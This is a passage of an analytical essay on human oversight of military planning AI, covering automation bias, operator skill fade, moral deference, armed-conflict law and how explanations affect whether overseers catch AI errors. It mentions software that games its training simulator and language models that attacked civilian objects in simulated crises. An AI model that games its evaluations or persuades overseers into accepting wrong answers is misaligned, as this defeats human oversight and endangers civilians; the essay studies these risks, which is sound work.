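Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't describe the commanders well, because they apparently didn't know that a machine had produced the claim and trusted it as a colleague's work. The report's standard format had removed the claim's origin, the one fact that might have made them careful. Having more officers read the report didn't help, because they all depended on the same unverified inference.

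Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where it came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that similar errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, and that the armed services have no joint guidelines for catching them.

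Nothing suggests that the chatbot was better at reading cargo records than a trained analyst. People accepted its conclusion because nobody compared it with the evidence until the last moment. There was time for that check only because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare. If the same report had supported a missile strike, the check might have come after the strike.

The officials stopped the boarding after tracing a factual claim back to the intelligence behind it, which didn't support the claim. They didn't need to be cleverer than the chatbot to do this. The major could check the software's factual claims the same way, but not its predictions.

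## How operators lose the skill to judge the machine

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could still read raw intelligence themselves. People keep a skill like this by using it, and an officer who spends every day approving a machine's work has little chance to use it.

Operators' loss of skill can reinforce itself, widening the competence gap even if nobody improves the software. Once the software does the planning, a major stops practising and loses skill at it. The major then spots fewer of the mistakes in the software's plans. This makes the software seem more reliable, so the major defers to it more and practises even less.

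In the made-up exercises, the software's plans succeeded 40% of the time in towns and the major's succeeded 50%, so the major was right to take over there. If two years of approving the software's plans cut the major's success rate in towns to 35%, taking over would make the results worse. Anyone who reviewed the record honestly would then be right to advise the major to defer everywhere, but only because the headquarters had let the major's skill decline.

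### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed factory control rooms and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a person stood by to take over. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. People also come to understand a process only by controlling it and seeing the results. Yet the operator has to take over just when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

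Watching the machine does not keep the operator alert. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay focused on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's "more serious irony" is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge concluded that if the company automated the decisions because human judgment was inadequate, the person monitoring them has "an impossible task". On this argument, skill fade makes oversight worse, but even a fully practised operator would face decisions they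 couldn't judge.

Operators do not always defer, however. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Air France flight 447

The UK Ministry of Defence gave the same warning in its 2018 note, which says that unpractised skills "wither" and that automation is one cause. The note calls the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 a "textbook case of skill fade and a failure to understand the situation". The airliner was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. It hit the Atlantic about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

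Skill fade is only part of the explanation. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill they needed. The autopilot had also switched itself off, which left the crew with no machine decision to judge. The crash is good evidence that people may be unable to take over from a machine at short notice, but weaker evidence about whether they can tell when a working machine is wrong.

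A headquarters needs different remedies for experienced officers who lose a skill and for new officers who never learn it. Both groups may also come to judge plans by the machine's standards, even if they still plan regularly.

### Skill that fades

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and turned it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, by 19 doctors with almost 28 years' experience on average. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from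 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The fall in detection may have causes other than lost skill. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

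The results with AI switched on strengthen these doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower share than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If skill, workload and patients had stayed the same, the doctors should have reached about 36% with AI. Either they became much worse in three months or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the unaided doctors in those trials had lost skill, which made AI look more useful than it was.

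In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to find growths may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats their result as an early signal.

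A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped. Given the uncertainty in these results, the true rate could still have fallen to about 23%. Since AI didn't help these doctors, they may never have relied on it much.

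Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if the loss is real but temporary. A temporary loss would be less worrying for an army that expects to recover its skills after its software fails than for the major, who has to check the software while using it every day.

Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to a letter by van de Sande and colleagues, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that excessive automation has also diminished pilots' manual skills. But tests of manual flying and unaided colonoscopy measure how well people do the task themselves, not how well they catch the machine's mistakes.

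### Skill that new officers never acquire

Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that later operators would lack those skills. The major learned to plan before the software arrived, but a lieutenant who joins the brigade now may never write a whole plan without it.

Experiments on learning suggest that relying on AI can leave people less able to work without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for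 help, or simply for the answer, on the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. On the last three, this group did worse and gave up more readily than people who had worked alone from the start.

Relying on AI can also impair learning in professionals. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The lower scores were associated with handing the work over to the AI, and engineers who engaged with its answers tended to keep their learning. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who engaged more may simply have been more motivated.

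An army could easily fail to notice that its operators are losing this skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A commander who assesses lieutenants only on the plans they produce with software would probably overestimate how well they plan without it, and might promote someone who has never planned alone to overseer.

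None of this proves lasting harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a test of whether people can still verify claims after using AI, notes that a poor score immediately after assistance does not show that the loss of skill will last. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found immediate benefits from AI and no later decline in skill. Most of these studies test people soon after they start learning something, while an officer's education takes years.

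### Standards that drift towards the machine's

An officer who sees a thousand of the software's plans will probably come to regard their usual features as signs of a good plan. If the software always leaves too small a reserve, a small reserve will start to look normal. The officer may still be able to write a plan by hand, but it will have the same weakness.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in a military journal article, *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, that if many headquarters use similar AI systems, officers will lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognise novelty, deception and surprise. A second officer would then be a poor check on the first, because both would have learned from the same software.

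Some of this drift would be an improvement, since a better planner is worth imitating. Suppose software answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an officer who has learned entirely from it always gives the same answers. The officer is also right 95% of the time, perhaps more often than any officer before, but catches none of the software's mistakes because the officer makes the same ones. An army that tested only how well its officers planned would see scores rise without noticing that it had lost an independent check on the software.

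There is little direct evidence of such drift. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, which suggests that they searched less for themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes another study in which people were more accurate while using AI, but over several weeks became less accurate on new items tested immediately after they used it. Neither finding shows that people had adopted the machine's standards.

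### The missing military evidence

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that command judgment develops through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it. This is plausible, but they do not measure the erosion, and no published study appears to have measured whether officers plan, or judge plans, less well after months of using AI.

Planning skills could be more vulnerable than colonoscopy skills. A doctor may examine several patients in a day, while a brigade staff might plan a river crossing only a few times a year, so leaving those plans to software would remove most of the staff's practice. But an understanding of why crossings fail may last longer than the ability to spot abnormalities during a colonoscopy.

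An army could find out whether planning software weakens its officers' own planning skill by giving the software to half of its brigades and testing every brigade's staff without it, before the change and again a year later. It would also have to test how well the officers judge the software's plans, since they might keep the ability to plan but lose the ability to judge, or the reverse.

### Practice without AI

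The usual remedy for fading skill is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and checking performance separately with and without it. The UK Ministry of Defence wants headquarters staff to practise "reversionary modes", the older ways of working they would use if their systems failed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also want officers to have an "analogue fallback".

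Practice is a good way to prepare for jamming, a cyberattack or a power cut, when the major's plan may be the only one available. It is also the best way to keep the major ready to take over in towns. But the major cannot learn from practice what is happening in today's battle. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A well-practised major who has not been following the battle would need a similar amount of time, but may have only one minute. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that a safe handover depends on awareness of the situation.

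Practice helps overseers much less when they have to judge plans better than their own. At best, it restores the skill they had before the software arrived. Suppose an overseer used to veto 60% of the software's wrong answers but, after losing skill, vetoes only 30%, while still vetoing 10% of its right answers. On yes-or-no questions, this overseer's vetoes improve decisions only if the software is right less than 75% of the time. Restoring the old skill through practice raises that limit to about 86%. If the software is right 95% of the time, the practised overseer's vetoes still make decisions worse, though by less than they would without practice.

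Overseers who still practice planning keep some ability to spot mistakes, even in a very good plan. Someone who has planned many crossings knows that vehicles need a way off the far bank and that engineers need time to clear mines, and may notice if a plan includes neither. This helps because omissions were the most common failure in the mission-analysis test. But the overseer is catching omissions with a checklist learned through experience, and that experience may not help them judge whether the eastern crossing is better than the western one.

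Officers could also practise judging plans by comparing two, predicting which would do better and then seeing the results of several hundred simulated battles. This would give them the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential, and it might teach them to recognise strengths in plans that they could not have written. Nobody has shown that this would work for military plans, and the officers would learn only about problems that the simulator can represent. Bainbridge likewise noted that no trainer can simulate unknown faults, and she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses.

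This training is hardest to justify when the software is very good. If the major wrote ten of every hundred wartime plans by hand under time pressure, about five of those ten would succeed instead of eight, so about three more operations would fail. Commanders would reasonably confine practice to exercises, where it takes time away from training to use the software well. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

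### AI as a trainer

AI may also help officers learn faster than they could without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes) reports a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

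Medicine also offers some encouraging evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. They found no decline in unaided detection after their centre introduced AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster and kept the improvement when working without AI. Weaker doctors neither improved significantly nor declined. The study covered only one centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system. It also had no randomised control group, so the better doctors might have improved anyway.

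Pedersen and colleagues expected less experienced doctors to learn a lasting skill from using AI. These doctors found larger polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after they stopped. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after stopping was not clearly higher than the rate before starting, so the study did not show that AI had taught the doctors to find more polyps on their own.

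Planning may be better suited to this kind of training, because officers get so little practice at it. With an AI opponent in a simulator, a lieutenant could attempt 50 river crossings in a month and see how each one ended, which no earlier generation could do. The learning experiments suggest that the lieutenant should write a plan before seeing the software's. Wu and colleagues found that people who reasoned more for themselves while AI was available made larger gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials in which the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

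The army would also need to monitor what the lieutenant was learning. If the same software wrote the plans, controlled the simulated enemy and graded the results, the lieutenant would probably pick up its blind spots along with its skill. Human instructors and different software could expose some of those blind spots. Okumura's results suggest teaching the basics without AI first, because the doctors who seemed to learn from AI were already good.

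If such training raised officers' success rate from 50% to 65%, it would halve the gap with software that succeeds 80% of the time. The officers would still plan worse than the software overall, but they would be much better prepared to take over in towns.

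## Whether a commander may defer to a better judge

Suppose a commander knows that the software is the better planner. Over a campaign, following its targeting advice would wrongly kill 40 civilians, while relying on the commander's own judgment would wrongly kill 100, with the same military result. It is hard to see how a conscientious commander could defend 60 more deaths for the sake of deciding personally.

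*Moral Deference*, a paper by the philosopher David Enoch, argues that morality sometimes requires people to defer to a moral expert, because they have a moral duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. The case for deferring to military software mostly requires only a weaker principle, because much of the software's advantage is in factual judgments, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. But other things may not be equal for a commander, who has legal duties and must answer to other people for the result.

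### Raz's test for following an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, most recently in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions in Raz's answer. Following the authority must help people act better on the reasons they already have. Acting on those reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. And the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. When all three hold, people should set aside their own contrary reasons instead of weighing the directive against them.

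The software in the fictional brigade meets the first condition in open country, where its plans succeed far more often than the major's, but not in towns. The second condition protects choices such as whom to marry, where making one's own mistakes is part of having a life of one's own. It gives the major's decisions little protection, because the people in the village gain nothing from the major's independence. The third condition is harder to meet. The major has reason to spare the village as well as to get the brigade across, so software that weighs only the crossing does not serve the major's reasons, however good its plans are.

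Raz's theory is about commands, while planning software gives advice. Raz saw little difference between the two for the person who follows them, and Kirby quotes a passage in which he compares obeying an authority with following advice or using a technical device. In each case people still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgment to decide what to follow. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that helping people act on their reasons is the wrong kind of ground for authority over them. This objection has little force here, because the commander needs a reason to follow the software, but the software doesn't need a right to be obeyed, and an officer who rejects its plan isn't disobeying anyone.

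Raz also wrote in 2006 that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, though Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the whole theory because of this requirement. The requirement seems right for a commander, because if the software is the better planner but the major has no good evidence of that, following it is a lucky guess.

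### Replacing one's own view or weighing it

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users like the major should treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, but hold back if the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system may not have considered. Lange rejects "AI Preemptionism", the view that users should drop their own opinion entirely. The usual argument for that view is that if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. Lange disagrees partly because users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know.

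The major could apply much of this list without being able to judge the plan. Fighting in a town is a question of domain, and the engineer's call about the collapsed bank is new evidence.

On a yes-or-no question, the two views usually lead to the same decision. Suppose the software identifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher and the major disagrees. The software is right 95% of the time and the major 70%, and their errors are independent. The major's disagreement lowers the odds that the vehicle is a launcher from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1 (19 × 3/7), or from 95% to 89%. If all errors are equally bad, the major should still follow the software. But if hitting the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, a strike makes sense only if the probability of a launcher is above 10/11, or about 91%, so the less accurate major's disagreement is enough to rule it out.

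This favours weighing over replacing, at least when lives are at stake. It also exposes a gap in Lange's four exceptions. If the major has merely read the same photograph differently, none of them clearly applies, and the rule would let the strike go ahead.

### Giving reasons for an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a commander can say only that the software recommended the strike, it is not clear that they have met any of these duties.

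The word "feasible" also supports deference. If following the software would cut wrongful deaths from 100 to 40, consulting it is a feasible precaution, and a commander who ignored it would have to justify that choice. The law doesn't require certainty either. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. That information includes the output of a well-tested system.

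The major may also have better reasons to offer than it first appears. In *Experts* (2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, Alvin Goldman points out that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to believe that those reasons are good. The major could give an inquiry facts that it can check: the software had identified such vehicles correctly in 95% of tests on similar ground, its photograph was two hours old, and no report contradicted it.

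A success rate over 1,000 attacks would not be enough for the rule on excessive harm, because it does not show how many people live beside this target or what destroying it would gain. The commander needs both estimates for each attack and must compare them. They can use the software's estimates if those are better than the staff's, but a bare recommendation to strike contains neither estimate. The same article requires them to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so their duty continues after they approve it.

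It is uncertain whether a court would accept a defence that relied heavily on a system's record. On this reading, though, the law leaves a commander room to defer to the software's estimates but very little room to defer to its final judgement.

### Aims and acceptable harm

A good planner can still be wrong about how much civilian harm is acceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions, and scored their choices for expected civilian casualties. All three models tested attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and a casualty score of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 attacks and a score of 17.6. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

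These models are now old, and newer ones may behave better. The differences between them still matter, because nothing suggests that anyone had decided how many civilian deaths each model should tolerate. The average casualty score across the simulations also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who checked the first few plans and then deferred would have approved a lower tolerance for casualties than the later plans reflected.

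Commanders can keep for themselves the choice of how to weigh the chance of success against civilian deaths by asking the software for several plans. Suppose one plan for a crossing has an 80% chance of success and 12 expected civilian deaths, another has a 74% chance and three deaths, and a third has a 60% chance and none. The commander can accept all these figures on trust and still decide which plan to carry out.

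How well this works depends on the options the software presents. If it leaves out a plan with a 78% chance of success and four deaths, the commander will not know that the plan is missing. Harm that nobody thought to count, such as the loss of a town's water supply, will not appear in the figures. Comparing plans also takes time. If the major had only one minute to decide, the brigade commander would need to have set limits before the battle.

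If software were also the better judge of acceptable harm, the argument in *Moral Deference* would apply to it. But it would be hard to establish that its judgment was better. According to Goldman, laypeople can check experts because questions that only an expert can answer today often become easy later. Most people can't predict an eclipse, for example, but on the day anyone in the right town can see whether the astronomer was right. No later event will reveal whether capturing a bridgehead justified 12 deaths. Researchers could test how well the software predicts what people decide after long reflection, but that test would make human judgment the standard.

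Enoch also tries to explain why moral deference seems wrong even when it is justified. Moral judgments come with emotions about the particular things that make an act good or bad, and someone who just takes an expert's word may not have those emotions. A commander who spares a village only because the software marked it in red has not cared about the people in it. That is a failing in the commander, but deferring to the software still saved the villagers' lives.

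### Blame without control

An officer who approves what they can't judge may also take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They could not read a crucial water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

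Elish's newer example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The self-driving software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the carmaker's automatic braking was off while that software was in control. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault but the backup driver might face charges. The driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

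The major could easily end up in the same position. Britain's rule that accountability can never pass to a machine ensures that someone will answer for a disaster, but not that it will be the right person. The log will record who pressed "accept", but probably not who decided two years earlier that one minute was long enough.

This is a serious complaint about how institutions assign blame, but it is a weaker argument against deference. Unfairness to the major matters much less than 60 lives. Refusing to defer wouldn't protect the major either, since an officer who overrules better software and loses soldiers is even easier to blame.

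People can fairly be held responsible for things they do not control at the time. A ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while they are asleep, because they trained the watch and wrote its orders. By the same reasoning, the major should be responsible for whether they used the software where the army had tested it, read the reports on the desk and kept to the limits on civilian harm. The officers who approved the software and set the one-minute deadline should be responsible for those decisions, and the company that built it for its defects.

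People do sometimes blame the manufacturer, as in Elish's counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the fault except from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the case before the accidents became public. The major will have less protection from blame, because the destruction of a school or village makes the news the same day, and the reject button will make it look as if the major could have prevented it. An army that wants to divide responsibility fairly has to do so before it starts using the system.

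### Surgeons, engineers and intelligence specialists

The best argument for letting a commander follow software is that commanders have always relied on people who know more than they do. A brigade commander can't judge whether a surgeon should amputate, whether an analyst has understood an intercepted message or whether a damaged bridge will carry a 60-tonne tank. When the engineer says the bridge will hold, the commander sends the tanks across, and nobody thinks the commander has given up command.

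The comparison depends on how the commander knows the engineer is worth trusting. Goldman asks how laypeople can choose between rival experts without becoming experts themselves, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Goldman considers past record perhaps the best of these. It also carries over best to software, because an army can test a program on thousands of old cases, though records from exercises are weaker evidence of how the program will perform in war.

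Credentials designed for people work badly for software. A surgeon's licence is evidence of more than the examination tests, because nearly everyone who can pass also has ordinary untested abilities, such as noticing that the wrong patient is on the table. Software that passes an officers' examination may lack abilities that every officer has. An update can also change software overnight, whereas a surgeon's abilities change little from month to month. An army would therefore have to certify each version for particular tasks.

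Counting the experts who agree on a claim overstates the evidence for it. Goldman uses probability theory to show that once one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disciples who believe whatever their guru believes therefore add no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the opinions of people who aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. For example, a disciple who chose the guru carefully gives some evidence that the guru is reliable. But a copy of a program has made no such choice, so ten identical copies that agree about the same data provide no more evidence than one.

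When the expert is a machine, how well it argues is the most misleading evidence of its expertise. Goldman thinks an expert who rebuts every point a rival makes, while the rival can't reply, has shown some sign of knowing more. Speed and polish are much poorer signs, because a skilled debater has both. A language model is quick and polished whether it is right or wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links visible machine reasoning to how much people believe the machine knows better and defer to it. Lange adds that AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt, whereas a commander can often hear doubt in an engineer's voice.

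As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with funding from drug companies. Although planning software has no career interests of its own, its supplier has a financial interest in getting its contract renewed.

The software's aims are a deeper worry. In *Trust in AI*, a RUSI paper on military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) note that trusting a person traditionally means believing in their goodwill as well as their competence. For AI, they require only positive expectations about its behaviour, whatever its motives. That is enough in situations like those in the software's tests. In a situation that nobody foresaw, an engineer will still want the tanks to get across safely, but software trained to score well in a simulator may produce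 a plan that would have scored well there and wouldn't get them across safely.

A commander who doubts an engineer can also ask them to share the risk by riding in the first tank. Software has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment won't make it more careful. But punishment also serves to remove people who fail, and an army can withdraw a program faster than it can dismiss a surgeon. It can also penalise the supplier. Balis and O'Neill expect that people who trust a mature AI system will also be trusting its provider.

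Military AI may differ most from human specialists in that every copy can fail at once. Suppose 20 brigades each have to cross a damaged bridge every night, and their engineers misjudge 5% of bridges independently. The engineers make one mistake a night on average, and five or more on only about one night in 400. If all 20 brigades use the same software, with the same error rate and fully shared errors, it makes no mistakes on 19 nights out of 20 and misjudges every bridge on the other night. The average is the same, but an army that can survive losing one crossing a night may not survive losing 20 at once. It might reasonably keep its engineers even if the software's error rate were only 4%. Real errors would be only partly shared, because bridges differ, but an enemy who discovered a common flaw could exploit it everywhere on the same night.

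*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. The major, at least, shouldn't have to solve it alone at night in one minute. Commanders rely on a medical service to examine surgeons, watch their results and stop the bad ones from operating, rather than vetting surgeons themselves. If an army does the same for its planning software, the major has good reason to follow the software's estimates within the limits the brigade commander has set. Without such checks, the major has much less reason to trust the software than to trust the engineer, even if the software is the better judge of bridges.

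## Explanations, confidence ratings and interface design

Even if an army has vetted its planning software thoroughly, the major using it still has only a minute to judge the plan on the screen. Much research on human-machine teams tries to improve that judgment by changing what the screen shows or what the operator must do before accepting the plan. An expert committee concluded in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Of these, making accurate decisions is the hardest for an overseer who plans less well than the software.

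### Explanations that persuade

An explanation gives the operator the software's reasons. The major might read that the eastern bank is firmer and that shelling in the west will hold the enemy's reserve there. The major then has to judge whether those reasons support the plan, which takes much of the same skill as planning. An operator who lacks that skill cannot tell a sound explanation from a plausible bad one.

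An explanation can make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. This may have happened in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, where added detail removed the extra reluctance to approve strikes proposed by AI.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between the two.

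Explanations that persuade people to accept an AI's recommendations can still be useful when the AI is very accurate. If people with these rates oversaw 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from software that is right 95% of the time, explanations would prevent about 45 wrongful rejections and lead people to accept about one more mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar point about organisations that must keep a human in the decision although the AI performs better. Explanations can bring the team closer to the AI's own accuracy, but they do so by reducing the human's influence on the decision, which is hard to count as stronger oversight.

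People may also like explanations without using them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users welcomed the explanations and, according to eye-tracking, looked at them, but accepted no more or less advice than before. The researchers concluded that the explanations had served as reassurance rather than as evidence to evaluate.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, each with an AI system's answer. The participants mostly could not check the answers themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers. One group saw the reasoning trace, the long text that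 a model generates before it answers. The table converts the results into hit rates (h) and false alarm rates (f), and its last column applies the veto formula for yes-or-no questions.

| Shown with the answer | h | f | h/f | A veto helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 49% | 34% | 1.4 | 59% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 1.6 | 62% |
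| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 1.8 | 65% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations merely persuaded them. Their figures are less clear-cut. Readers of the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of readers who saw the arguments for and against. Each rate in the table rests on about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven percentage points between groups means little. The arguments for and against produced the highest hit rate, which is valuable if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target.

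The last column matters more than the ranking because it shows that, although every kind of explanation helped these readers somewhat, none would have let them improve on software that is right more than about two-thirds of the time.

The readers were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful, but only 57% of the full traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. An army that asked its operators which explanations they preferred might well buy the most persuasive ones.

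Mistakes may be harder to catch in more accurate software, even when it explains its answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a reader can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its written justification. The most accurate of the seven models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers missed more of their mistakes. Training that rewards preferred answers had a similar effect on one small model. When readers had missed a wrong maths answer shown on its own, the justification helped them catch it 72% of the time before that training and 60% of the time after it.

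Most of these readers were AI models standing in for people, so the figures are only a rough guide to human overseers. In a check with 19 students, justifications slightly lowered accuracy, from 83.6% to 80.9%. Still, the result supports the suspicion that an overseer's hit rate falls as the software improves. Rewriting the justifications more clearly did not reliably help. Readers did better when the text contained new information, such as a note that the model had reached different answers in other attempts at the same problem.

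### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

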